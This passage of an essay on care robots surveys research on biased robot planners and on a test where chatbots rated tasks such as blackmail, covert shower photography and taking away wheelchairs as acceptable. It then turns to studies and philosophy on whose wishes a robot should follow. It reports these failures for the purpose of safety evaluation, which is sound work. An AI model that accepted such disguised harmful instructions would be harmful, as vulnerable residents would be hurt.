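Using a different word for the same characteristic could also change the answer. GPT-3.5 chose a sad face for a "mute" person but not for a "nonspeaking" one. It predicted that a "Gypsy" person's room would be dirty, but not a "Romani" person's. The researchers deliberately included some offensive terms because people who talk freely to a robot will use them. In a care home, the wording of a resident's notes could affect how the robot treats her, and the nurse who wrote them would have no reason to suspect it.

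A care home could not solve this by hiding disabilities from the robot, because the robot needs to know that a resident is blind to tell her aloud that it is putting a cup by her left hand. It can also be hard to tell whether a detail should affect a robot's decision. For example, both models gave low rescue priority to able-bodied people, which the researchers consider largely reasonable because disasters often harm disabled people more.

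The test made the models choose by completing sentences, which gave them no way to object to the question. A chatbot asked in ordinary conversation whether blind people deserve less trust would probably object. The test is therefore a poor guide to what the models would say in conversation, but a fairer guide to how robots using the same planning method would behave, because their models cannot object either.

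### Harmful instructions

In a second test, the researchers told four chatbots available in December 2023 that they controlled a robot with arms, and asked them to rate how difficult various tasks were. In one version of the test, the chatbots also had to assess whether each task was acceptable. Some tasks were ordinary chores such as making coffee, while 31 others were harmful, including theft, blackmail and secret photography. A few of the harmful tasks were also impossible to do properly, such as picking out criminals by their appearance.

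| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Times an impossible task was rated feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Azeem and colleagues classed a chatbot as unsafe if it made even one such error, much as engineers would ground a new type of aircraft if a critical part failed in early tests. All four chatbots were unsafe by this standard. The first column of results is the most convincing, because a chatbot can truthfully say that a harmful task is feasible without agreeing to do it.

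All four chatbots rejected "sexual predation" when it was named, but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. People who intend harm rarely say so, and someone might give a care robot the same instruction and present it as a precaution against falls.

The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was taking away people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, without their permission. They may have misclassified this as tidying. A carer might well move walking frames into a corner at lunch so that nobody trips over them, but a resident who needs her frame to walk is then stuck at the table. If the planners in RobotValues favour safety, they could make the same mistake in trying to prevent trips.

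Asking the chatbots to rate acceptability as well as difficulty reduced their errors from about a fifth of the tasks to about an eighth. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The result still gives some support for a separate check that considers only whether an action is acceptable.

King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) announced the study's publication in a journal and called popular models "currently unsafe" for general use in robots. The 2024 version of the study tested models that developers have since replaced several times, so it is better evidence of which failures to look for than of how often today's models would fail.

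### Whether stronger models would choose better

The models in RobotValues were weaker than the best available. Han and colleagues chose models made for or used in robotics and left out general ones such as ChatGPT. They wanted to include Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, but running it on more than 8,000 pictures would have been too expensive and slow. Most of the models they tested have between 2 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The results are still relevant to robots that need a small, fast model on board.

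Researchers have tested many larger language models on moral questions in text, with mixed results. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* covers 52 models that had to choose whom a self-driving car should save. Commercial models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters gave answers fairly close to people's, for example in saving more lives and in putting people before animals. However, updates to a model did not reliably bring its answers closer to people's. A supplier's update might therefore change the priorities of a care home's robots.

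Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models relied on different moral foundations from people and from one another, and that more capable models differed more from people. He gave the models a survey based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on several foundations, such as care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. He then compared their answers with those of a representative sample of people.

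The two studies may be compatible because they address different questions. Most people agree that a car should hit one person rather than five, so a model can match their choice without giving every value the same weight as they do. Haidt's survey is about the weights themselves. When an owner refuses her pills, almost everyone agrees that her health and her freedom both matter, but it is hard to decide how much each counts.

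*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compares the verdicts and reasons that people and language models gave on 500 moral questions. The models' verdicts often matched those of the majority of people, but their reasons gave different emphasis to considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises. This is a problem for anyone who wants to approve a robot because its verdicts match people's. If an owner refuses her medicine, a planner that leaves her alone because the medicine is unimportant will behave differently from one that respects her refusal only when the medicine is important.

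Stronger models have controlled real robots, but mostly in tests of other abilities. Robocurve's trials with robot arms, for example, covered only plainly hazardous tasks. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and other leading models on skills robots need, such as judging distance. Astra's depth estimates were off by about 31 centimetres on average, and Argon's by about 93. A planner with errors this large could misjudge whether the crying woman was sitting in the water or well clear of it, and so how urgently the floor needed cleaning.

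## Whose values should the robot follow when people disagree?

A planner that carried out every instruction perfectly would still need a way to determine whose instructions to follow. In February 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that studies the design and regulation of robots, tested opinion on this with two invented patients, described in Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015). Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, is too frail to cook or fetch things, so a care robot does this for her. Her doctor advises her to stop drinking, but she orders the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has left him unable to move his right side. His doctor recommends a healthy diet to lower the risk of another stroke, but he orders junk food.

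### How ownership changed the answers

The initiative received 325 responses. More than three quarters of respondents thought a robot belonging to the patient should obey such orders at least some of the time. Fewer than half thought so when someone else owned the robot. Most of the change was between "always" and "never". Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey said someone else's robot never should.

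When the initiative asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, respondents split evenly. This can be consistent with their other answers. Support for obeying fell by more than 25 percentage points, and the half who thought ownership was relevant could account for the whole drop.

Respondents expressed three attitudes in their comments. Some put personal autonomy first, often arguing that people may do what they like with their property. Others thought the robot should do whatever was best for the patient's health. A third group looked for a compromise, such as a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys, or one that the patient and the doctor program together. One respondent wanted robots to "be wrong once in a while", as human nurses are. This surprised the initiative's members, most of whom had technical backgrounds and had assumed the aim was to make robots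 do the right thing as often as possible.

Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) polled readers of the robotics website who chose to respond, and probably few of them were housebound people who drink. The results are therefore better evidence of which facts sway people than of how many people hold each view. The poll also grouped together all owners other than Emma, although a hospital, a worried daughter and an insurance company would have different reasons for refusing her a drink. It did not specify how well Emma could understand her situation. Bassani, in *Robot caregivers how much interaction with a robot is socially acceptable*, admits to the same omission in another of the initiative's polls.

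### What older people and their carers said

Researchers on a European robot project put similar conflicts to people who were much closer to them. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, report on 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The 123 participants were older people, relatives and friends who cared for someone, and professional carers. They discussed four invented owners of a robot called Care-O-bot:

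- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and should walk more, but she sends the robot to the kitchen for her water and tells the nurse that she is moving about.
- Frank, 89, resists his daughter's plan to have the robot introduce him to an online fishing forum.
- Nina, 70, is rude to her carers, and her robot reacts badly to rudeness.
- Louis often falls but will not let the robot alert anyone, and he uses it to gamble online.

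Draper and Sorell had proposed six values for such robots: autonomy, safety, privacy, social connectedness, independence (acting on one's choices without much help) and enablement (gaining or regaining everyday abilities). They argued that autonomy should take priority when these conflict. The participants mostly agreed, except where someone might come to serious harm. In every group, the prevailing view was that Louis's robot should call for help if he could not get up, whatever he had told it. He could still choose whom it called and, within narrow limits, how long it waited, which one professional carer suggested should be ten minutes.

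Participants were much less willing to let a robot interfere with drinking, smoking, diet or lack of exercise. Yet years of whisky may harm Emma more than an hour on the floor would harm Louis. Treating the two cases differently may be justified because Louis, once he has fallen, may be unable to get help even if he changes his mind. Emma can still change her mind and stop drinking, although addiction makes this hard.

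Most participants wanted people to settle such conflicts by talking. Older people looked for compromises, such as having Frank try the forum once. Relatives relied on persuasion, and one suggested opening the forum in front of Frank and pretending it was an accident. Professionals preferred to negotiate, for instance by letting Marie schedule her walks around a favourite television programme. If talking failed, the older participants tended to think the older person's wishes should prevail. The professionals were less ready to give way, partly because they had other clients to look after. One would have told Louis that he could not keep living at home without the fall alerts, leaving him little choice.

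Many participants doubted that a robot could negotiate at all. It could wear a person down by repeating a request long after a human carer would have given up. If it refused to fetch Marie's water until she walked to the kitchen, she might become dehydrated.

*Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) examined what the same groups had said about Marie. Some of the older participants assumed that she had agreed to the robot's tasks before it arrived, and so thought it could sometimes disobey her. "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house," said one. Another asked why anyone would see a doctor and then not take the medicine. But patients often do this, and their doctors usually keep treating them.

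The relatives in the study thought it less important to respect the choices of people with cognitive impairment. The researchers recruited only older people without cognitive decline, so the study did not include the views of people with such an impairment.

### More recent studies

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied plans for a robot that would remind residents of a Swiss nursing home about therapy and walk there with them. They interviewed or held group discussions with 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In the interviews, participants chose the three most important of 14 values for each part of the robot's job. The researchers identified 22 values in all, including some that were not among the original 14, such as collaboration and efficiency.

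All the groups agreed that the robot should accept a resident's refusal to attend therapy. Everyone except the residents wanted it to try to persuade them first, and the therapists wanted it to notify them of a refusal. Caregivers were stricter about residents who wanted to walk back alone, because some residents could not judge the danger. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision and tell the staff. This would work well if a member of staff were free to come, but homes are often interested in robots because they are short of staff.

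All three relatives also objected to giving the robot information about the family, even though it would make conversation with the resident more personal. A resident's consent to share her life story does not cover private information about her relatives, such as her son's divorce.

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 people who reported working in or having links with healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched videos of robots that delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or supported walking. Most rated all four kinds favourably. They also wanted human oversight, where a person can watch, correct or stop a machine's decisions.

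The participants shared many concerns but understood them differently. When they discussed fairness, the Americans tended to mean biased algorithms, while the Mexicans and Chileans usually meant who could afford a robot. Both groups were wary of robots in psychiatric and children's wards, where patients might not understand what the machine was. One participant would have asked the family for consent if the patient had dementia. The researchers recruited everyone through an online panel and did not survey patients, so their results cannot show whether patients would accept their families consenting for them.

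### Five answers to Emma's case

These studies suggest several people or bodies that might have the final say. The table applies each answer to three versions of Emma's case.

| Who decides | Emma understands the risk | Her daughter paid for the robot | Emma has advanced dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | The robot brings the drink | The robot brings the drink | It may bring more after she forgets the last one |
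| The owner | It brings the drink if Emma owns it | The daughter decides | If Emma owns it, it still obeys her |
| Professional standards | Staff advise her but usually accept her choice | Payment makes no difference | Staff judge what is good for her |
| An earlier agreement | The robot keeps to her terms | The daughter may have influenced the terms | The terms may no longer suit her |
| A public body | Emma chooses within general limits | The daughter cannot override the limits | The limits protect her but do not settle the matter |

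A drinker who can walk to the cupboard needs nobody's permission. If the robot refuses to fetch Emma a drink, she has less freedom than other drinkers only because she is frail. This is a strong reason to let the patient decide. A friend might also refuse to pour her a whisky, but Emma could ask another friend, whereas the robot may be her only help until morning. But her wishes may change during the day. At breakfast she may sincerely ask the robot to bring her nothing after the second glass, and at ten in the evening she may order a third.

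Dementia makes this harder, since she may forget both the second glass and the doctor's warning. A diagnosis alone does not show whether she can decide, because many people with early dementia fully understand what a glass of sherry is. Somebody has to find out how much she understands. A robot that treated every memory lapse as incapacity would take the decision from her too soon.

The case for letting the owner decide is weaker than the poll suggests. Owning a robot does not give someone rights over the person it looks after. Paying a human carer's wages would not give Emma's daughter the right to ration her mother's sherry. She could decline to buy the whisky, and she could stop paying for the robot. But if Emma relies on the robot for meals, the threat to remove it gives her daughter nearly as much control as the right to command it. Participants in Draper and Sorell's focus groups did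 not think relatives could block an older person's choices merely to protect an inheritance, though some supported limiting Louis's bets to what he could afford. An insurer that owned the robot would have its own financial reason to refuse Emma.

Professional standards only partly settle whose values the robot should follow. Robohub's account of the poll describes a robot that brings the drink as going "against doctor's orders", but Emma's doctor only gave advice, and doctors generally have to accept that a patient who understands the risk may ignore it. Professionals do add knowledge, though. For example, someone who is physically dependent on alcohol can have seizures if she stops suddenly, so a robot that switched overnight from "always" to "never" could put Emma in hospital.

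Professionals also disagree. In earlier research that Zhong and Schmiedel describe, medical staff worried about an older woman's dignity when a robot filmed her in the bathroom to detect falls, and wanted it to stop if she asked. Caregivers thought that watching her was part of their duty. But the two groups made similar decisions about a person who ignored a robot's reminders to take medicine. The robot's job also matters, since a servant might pour a drink that a nurse would not. The focus groups saw the robot variously as a servant, a companion and a health worker.

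An agreement made beforehand could settle many details. Draper and Sorell want providers to explain what the robot can do, ask the person which functions would be useful, and tell her how she can refuse or stop cooperating. She could then try living with and without the robot before committing. If she repeatedly broke the agreement, the provider would discuss the evidence with her before removing the robot. Emma might agree to two glasses an evening and one reminder if she asked for a third. The limit on reminders matters because a robot that pushes too hard when someone refuses medicine could become quite authoritarian, as the philosopher Lambèr Royakkers warns in TU Eindhoven's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home*.

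The agreement would do little for Emma if she could cancel it at ten in the evening, but if she could never cancel it, she would be bound permanently by an old decision. A reasonable solution would be for any change to take effect the next morning. She must also consent freely. One focus group participant assumed that Marie had not had to choose between the robot and a care home. Another wanted users to sign a statement that they accepted the robot instead of a care home. A signature obtained that way would be weak evidence of what Emma wants.

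After Emma develops dementia, an agreement she made earlier at least preserves some of her own views. But suppose she gave up alcohol at 68 and told the robot never to bring her any. At 75 she no longer remembers why, and she enjoys the small sherry a neighbour pours her on Sundays. It is far from obvious that the robot should enforce her earlier wish.

A public body could set limits that no owner, maker or contract may override. It might require robots to call for help after a serious fall, and forbid them to withhold water or hide medicine in food. Such rules would protect Emma even from a well-meaning family. But the public body cannot know whether alcohol is her main pleasure or the cause of her falls, so a general ban on it would treat every older person with a robot as a patient. Providers worried about legal liability may still press for strict limits.

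These answers conflict less if each covers a different part of the decision. The public body can set a few limits, an agreement can fill in the details, and professionals can assess whether Emma understands the risk. The owner can decide whether to provide the robot, but should give notice before taking it away. Emma decides the rest. Under this arrangement, the robot brings her the whisky if she understands what the whisky is doing to her, and it brings Jack his junk food on the same terms. If she has advanced dementia, someone who speaks for her sets the amount with medical advice, and takes account of what she enjoys now as well as what she once signed. The arrangement works least well when her understanding comes and goes during an evening, because the robot can't rely on a morning assessment to judge whether she understands the risk when she asks for a drink.

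### Why averaging can fail the person most affected

A robot could follow the average view of everyone concerned, but its decision can then depend on how many people are asked. Suppose that Emma, her son, her daughter, her doctor and her nurse each give a number from 0 (never bring the drink) to 10 (always bring it). Emma says 10 and the others say 3. The average is 4.4, so a robot that obeys only at 5 or above refuses her. If the robot had asked only Emma and her doctor, the average would have been 6.5 and it would have brought her the drink.

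Counting Emma's answer twice would raise the average to about 5.3, but four more relatives who said 3 would bring it back to 4.4. A large enough family could outvote her whatever fixed extra weight her answer received. The calculation also treats all five answers as the same kind of thing, although only Emma's concerns her own body and evening.

A carer also can't learn how a particular patient feels from an average over many strangers. Americans in the survey by Londoño and colleagues rated robots that help patients into bed about 5.5 out of 7 overall, but some thought that being moved by a machine would take away patients' dignity, while others thought it would spare them the embarrassment of depending on another person. Counting how often people mention a value can mislead in the same way. Autonomy came up less often than safety in the Swiss nursing home, which Zhong and Schmiedel put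 down to the robot's task, since autonomy mattered mainly when a resident refused to go. But it might have been the only value that mattered to a resident who refused.

Averaging people's preferences works fairly well for shared matters that affect everyone about equally, such as when a robot should vacuum the corridor. It works badly for private matters, but an AI model that has learned from majority votes may use it there too, even if nobody chose that.

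### Decisions hidden in the default settings

Before anyone gives Emma's robot an instruction, its maker has decided whether it fetches alcohol, whether it records her request, who can read the record and who can change these settings. If the maker gives full control to whoever opens the account, and the daughter opened it when she paid, then she decides, as the owner. This happens during installation, so the family may never discuss or notice it. Other defaults, such as a planner's learned tendency to put safety before privacy, do not appear in any menu.

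A default can also protect people. Most participants in the focus groups supported a fall alert that users could adjust but not switch off. However, they had the chance to discuss it, unlike a buyer who clicks through a set-up screen. Draper and Sorell would give the older person control over who sees the robot's data, so Emma's record should stay closed to her daughter until Emma agrees.

Makers have to choose defaults, even though people disagree about small things. One resident of the Swiss home was content for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission first. When makers don't know what a resident prefers, they should choose the default whose mistakes are easier to correct. Here that means asking first, because a resident who doesn't want to be asked can tell the robot to stop, while one who does can object only after it has come in.

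## Is the right action enough, or must a carer understand and care?

Suppose a robot's owner refuses a pill and the robot responds exactly as a good nurse would, even ringing the pharmacist about a lower dose and leaving the final decision to the owner. Some critics think no machine could reliably choose this well. Others think something important would be missing even if it did, because the robot would not understand what it was doing or care what happened to its owner.

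### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, an early program that held typed conversations. People credited it with human qualities, although it was very simple, and this made him think about what else they might entrust to computers. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises the book of that name, which he published in 1976. His argument runs roughly as follows:

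1. Some decisions call for compassion and wisdom.
2. Computers will always lack these qualities, however intelligent they become.
3. People should therefore never let computers make such decisions, even if computers are able to.

Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a calculation that someone could eventually program, from choosing, which requires judgement. Judgement can take account of emotions and other things that have no numerical value. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he accepted that a robot might develop a sense of itself, and was willing to consider it "a kind of animal". He still thought that only humans ought to attempt certain acts of thought.

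It is hard to say which ones. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) thought that even readers who weren't alarmed by the book could use it to sharpen their moral criteria. Weizenbaum's own criteria were not very sharp. In an article that Stephen Downes criticises, Weizenbaum rejected projects that ought to disgust any civilised person, and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. One of his examples was automatic speech recognition, which talking care robots now depend on.

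His argument also leaves open why compassion is needed. A nurse may need it to notice that the owner is frightened and to take her fear seriously. If so, compassion is a means to a good decision, and a robot that decided equally well without it would not need it. But compassion may also matter in itself, because a frightened person needs someone who cares what happens to her. Testing a robot's choices could not settle that version of the objection. That version is more about who keeps the owner company than who decides on her medicine, though, and a nurse could sit with her while a robot checked the dose.

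### Whether anyone could write moral judgement down

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against weapons that choose their own targets. John Danaher sets out the first on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015). With "machine" in place of "weapon", it reads:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
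2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. A machine therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

To support the second premise, Purves and his colleagues draw on John McDowell, who thought that mechanically applying any moral code, however subtle, would eventually seem wrong in some case. Hart's point about the open texture of rules is similar. Jonathan Dancy goes further, holding that human moral judgement does not rely on general principles at all. Purves and his colleagues also cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions.

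Danaher finds the second premise plausible but uncertain. He thinks the first neglects machine learning, in which a machine infers its own principles from sample cases. Robots that run on vision-language models have since provided some evidence for his view.

A defender of the argument could reply, like the sceptic about neural networks, that a trained network still only follows code. But McDowell was writing about rules that a person could draw up and apply mechanically. If "codifiable" means only that a computer could store whatever produces a judgement, we have little reason to accept the second premise.

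### Acting for the right reasons

The other argument grants that a machine might choose as well as a person:

1. Whoever makes a decision about life and death in war ought to make it for the right moral reasons.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all.
3. It is therefore wrong to leave such decisions to a machine, even if it chooses as a good soldier would.

Purves and his colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers, a racist and a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. Even if both killed only lawful targets, most people would be uneasy about sending them to war. In *Care Norms and Carebots*, Respess (2026) similarly warns that if we accept the appearance of empathy as a substitute for real empathy, we may end up endorsing "sociopathic caregiving".

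Purves and his colleagues accept that the reasons behind a decision are not all that matters. They distinguish three kinds of mistake, all of which a robot could make when its owner refuses her pills. It makes an empirical mistake if it fails to notice that she is dizzy, a moral one if it gives too little weight to her wishes, and a practical one if it rings the pharmacist after closing time. Machines may turn out to make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. In Danaher's example, a human soldier with sound moral judgement picks a wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the battlefield, while a machine without moral reasons does so 5% of the time. It would be hard to tell the families of the additional victims that the soldier had better reasons. Purves and his colleagues concede that a big enough improvement could outweigh their objection.

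*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, and argues that a machine incapable of acting for the wrong ones is morally preferable. Something similar is true of carers. A tired nurse may press pills on an owner because arguing takes too long, a motive a robot doesn't have. But the robot's maker may have programmed it to press her because the provider earns more when residents take their medicine. In that case there is still a bad motive, but it belongs to the maker, whom the owner will never meet.

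Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, imagines a war in which countries send only machines to fight, in a zone without civilians, and accept the result. Nobody gets hurt, so he thinks a theory that condemns these machines must be wrong. The example damages the argument of Purves and his colleagues less than it seems to, because they object to machines deciding whether people live or die, and no machine in this war does that.

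In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Jen Semler disputes the premise that machines cannot act for reasons. She divides responding to moral reasons into three abilities: noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, treating them as counting for or against an action, and acting differently if they change. She argues that none of these requires consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the agent. A robot that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, and that causing pain is wrong. People, too, often make moral decisions without much feeling, or against their feelings.

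Semler also requires moral understanding, which she analyses as a set of further abilities. These include explaining in one's own words why something is wrong, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case. She does not claim that any existing machine meets all these requirements.

In a care home, fewer decisions are about life and death, and the argument from reasons carries less weight. A nurse who brings a resident water at the right time only because she wants a promotion still relieves the resident's thirst. But good motives help make care reliable. A nurse who cares whether the resident is comfortable will probably notice things that nobody asked her to check, and will keep noticing them when her manager is away. A robot without motives would need to be reliable in some other way.

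### Deception and recognition

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, later restated the objection to autonomous weapons in terms of respect, since a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. Critics of care robots had raised a related complaint years earlier. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, imagine a care home where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents. Apart from relatives and community service workers, the residents need never speak to anyone from outside. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged care consultant, consider this a dystopia, partly because the robots would deceive people:

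1. Robot companions comfort people by seeming to care about them and to be pleased to see them.
2. Robots do not care about anyone.
3. The comfort therefore depends on a false belief.
4. It is bad for people to be wrong about whether anyone cares for them, even if the mistake makes them happy.
5. Such comfort therefore harms them, however pleasant it is.

The third step does not hold for everyone. An owner may know that her companion is a machine and enjoy it anyway, as people enjoy characters in novels. But it can be hard to tell whether an owner knows this. Respess reports that many older users try to help robots that seem lost, tell off people who mistreat them, or suggest that a robot prefers one person to another. Some may be playing along and others confused. Makers could reduce the confusion by not having a robot tell its owner that it missed her, although no honest wording will help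 someone with advanced dementia who cannot remember what the robot is. The argument also doesn't apply to a robot that lifts people or asks about pills without pretending to be fond of anyone.

The Sparrows also object that robots would deny older people *recognition*, which is being acknowledged by others as people who matter. This objection does not depend on anyone being deceived. *Robots in aged care* (Sparrow, 2015) assesses life in an all-robot home by objective elements of welfare, which make a life go well whether or not the person feels happy. If recognition is one of these elements and robots cannot give it, the residents are badly off even if they are content and know exactly what the robots are.

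This is a strong argument against leaving someone entirely to machines, but it does not rule out every care robot. A robot that does the lifting may increase the recognition a resident gets, if it frees her carer to sit and talk. If the home cuts the carer's hours instead, the resident loses some of the little attention she had. The Sparrows propose testing the ethics of robots in aged care through a deliberative process that includes older people. That seems sensible, because a resident knows better than a designer whether the carer who washes her is good company or barely looks at her.

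### What carers might lose

The philosopher Shannon Vallor considers what robots would do to carers. In her view, as Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, describe it, looking after people is how carers develop the skills of care and become empathetic human beings. The argument against handing this work over is then:

1. People develop the skills of care, and empathy, partly by looking after others.
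2. The more care robots provide, the less practice people get.
3. Handing care over to robots therefore tends to leave people less caring and less able to care.

*Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (The New Atlantis, 2011) asks whether any good can come of making robots more responsible so that people can be less so.

One reply is that care is meant to help patients, not to improve their carers. Nobody would leave a resident waiting in bed so that a trainee could practise patience. Practice can also make carers less kind. A daughter who has to lift her father six times a night may mainly learn to resent him, and she might treat him more kindly if a robot did the lifting. The argument depends on which tasks robots take over and what carers do with the time saved.

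But if carers did lose their skills, patients would suffer as well. Someone has to notice when a robot is treating a resident badly, and take over when it breaks down. Developers also need experienced carers to judge difficult cases, as the Andersons needed ethicists. Respess thinks front-line human carers must continue to set the norms for robots, but notes that they have no obligation to train their potential replacements.

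### The case for judging care by its results

Defenders of care robots can answer that results matter most to the person receiving care. If a woman's pills make her dizzy and she falls and breaks her hip, the injury is just as bad whether or not her carer meant well.

Human carers are often unavailable, and not only in Japan and Korea. Smith (2019) reports in *Can robots solve our aged care crisis?* that the share of Australians over 85 will probably double by 2066, and that the country would need two to three times as many aged care workers before 2050. Those carers who do come may be rushed, and a few are cruel. Amanda Sharkey, who studies robots at the University of Sheffield and is wary of robot companionship, accepts that robots could spare older people the rudeness of carers who are tired, stressed or overworked. A robot could still hurt someone through a fault or a bad default setting.

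People also often accept help given without affection. Few patients ask whether their surgeon likes them, and people who use a stairlift do not usually want to be carried upstairs by someone fond of them instead. Some people would even prefer a machine's help with washing or using the toilet, because help from a stranger, even a kind one, may embarrass them more.

The case for accepting right action alone is strongest when the alternative to a robot is nobody, as it may be at three in the morning. It is weaker as a general policy, because whether a carer is available depends partly on how many the home decides to employ. Its supporters also tend to count only results that are easy to record, such as falls and missed doses. If a resident wants someone to care how she is, having such a person is also a result that matters to her. Sharkey and Sharkey (2014), in *Machines will spoon-feed us in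 our dotage, but can they care?*, ask readers whether they would like to be left "exclusively" to robots, which may hold a hand but cannot empathise. A reader could answer no and still want a robot at night.

### Which objections survive good choices

If robots came to choose as well as good nurses, the argument about codifiability would fail, because it was meant to show that they could not. The part of Weizenbaum's objection that concerns wisdom would fail too. The argument from reasons would survive, since it was designed for machines that choose well, but it would matter little in most everyday decisions. The complaint about deception would still apply to robots that pretend to be fond of people, and the complaint about recognition would be unaffected. Vallor's worry would grow, because a better robot leaves people with fewer reasons to do the caring themselves.

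It might be hard to show that a robot had met this standard. The New Atlantis points out that when a supposedly superior machine makes a choice that looks wrong, we cannot easily tell whether it has made a mistake or seen something we missed. If a robot lets a resident skip her heart pills and a good nurse would not, the robot's earlier record does not settle which of them is right, so the staff would need reasons they could check.

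### Activities done for a result and activities valuable in the doing

The objections that survive depend on whether a person needs to do the work, which varies by task. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe sort tasks by their main point. In a *goal-directed* activity, the main point is a result outside the activity, as when people drive to work to get there or have surgery to recover. In a *practice-oriented* activity, the main point is doing it. Someone who meets friends for a drink would not be satisfied with a machine that delivered the same news and quenched her thirst. Most activities have points of both kinds, and people can describe the same activity in different ways.

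Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe's main example is lifting. It can be described as moving a patient safely from bed to wheelchair at a suitable angle and speed. It can also be described as an interaction in which a vulnerable patient learns to trust the carer, who makes eye contact, talks to her and checks her physical and neurological condition. That trust may later help the patient to be honest about her symptoms or take her medicine. The table gives both kinds of description for three activities that they do not discuss.

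| Activity | Result | Value in the doing | What a robot might take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | She is safely in the wheelchair | Trust, conversation, a chance to notice changes | All of it, if she sees lifting as transport |
| Feeding | She has eaten enough without choking | Company at a meal | The spoon, while someone sits with her |
| Comforting | She is calmer | Someone minds that she is upset | Playing music or fetching a person |
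| Breaking bad news | She knows her diagnosis | Someone stays with her and takes in what it means for her | Repeating the details later |

How easily feeding can be handed to a robot can depend on the person. A man who cannot use his arms may be delighted to eat alone at his own pace with a robot he controls, while a widow may eat properly only when someone sits down with her. Comforting is harder to hand over, because much of the comfort comes from knowing that someone cares. Giving bad news is harder still, though a patient might prefer to read a result in private before she talks to anyone.

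When two descriptions of an activity are equally reasonable, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would let the patient choose between them. A patient may reasonably prefer a machine if she sees lifting as transport, or refuse it if she sees lifting as a moment of human contact. They accept that a nursing home cannot follow every preference, because it has other residents and complex procedures, and that a lifting robot should not release someone over the side of a high balcony even if she asks. They also warn that once an institution has invested heavily in robots, it may use them whatever patients want. Patients have a real choice only if homes keep enough staff to care for those who refuse robots.

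Sometimes a robot can take over the physical part of a care task while a nurse keeps the contact with the patient and the responsibility. Nurses on children's cancer wards collect urine to test for toxins from chemotherapy. The toxins can pass through skin, and nurses often lack the time to put on protective clothing. Van Wynsberghe proposed a robot, the "wee-bot", that would collect the sample from the toilet or waste bin. It would enter the bathroom only after a nurse had confirmed that she was there. When the robot came out, she would decide whether to send it to the laboratory or have it analyse the sample itself. The nurse would avoid the toxins but still see the child and remain responsible for passing on the result.

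This way of sorting tasks has a weakness when a home applies it one task at a time. A manager might find a goal-directed part in lifting, another in feeding and a third in the night round, and give each to a robot for a good reason. By the end of the year a resident might hardly see anyone, although no single decision looked wrong. The wee-bot avoids this by requiring the nurse to be present, but this takes up much of the time a busy ward would hope to save.

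### The dispute over artificial moral agents

The wee-bot leaves the ethical decisions to the nurse. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins question whether engineers should build machines to make such decisions at all. They criticise six reasons that people in machine ethics had given for doing so:

- such machines are inevitable;
- they would prevent harm;
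- the public needs them in order to trust robots;
- they would prevent immoral use;
- they would reason about morality better than humans do;
- building them would teach us about human morality.

Much of the dispute about inevitability is over whether being in a morally charged situation is the same as having a moral role. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of Corti, a system that advises the person answering a phone call on the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. The situation may be life-threatening, but the person makes the final decision. They also consider therapy dogs, which help to look after people without any ethical reasoning.

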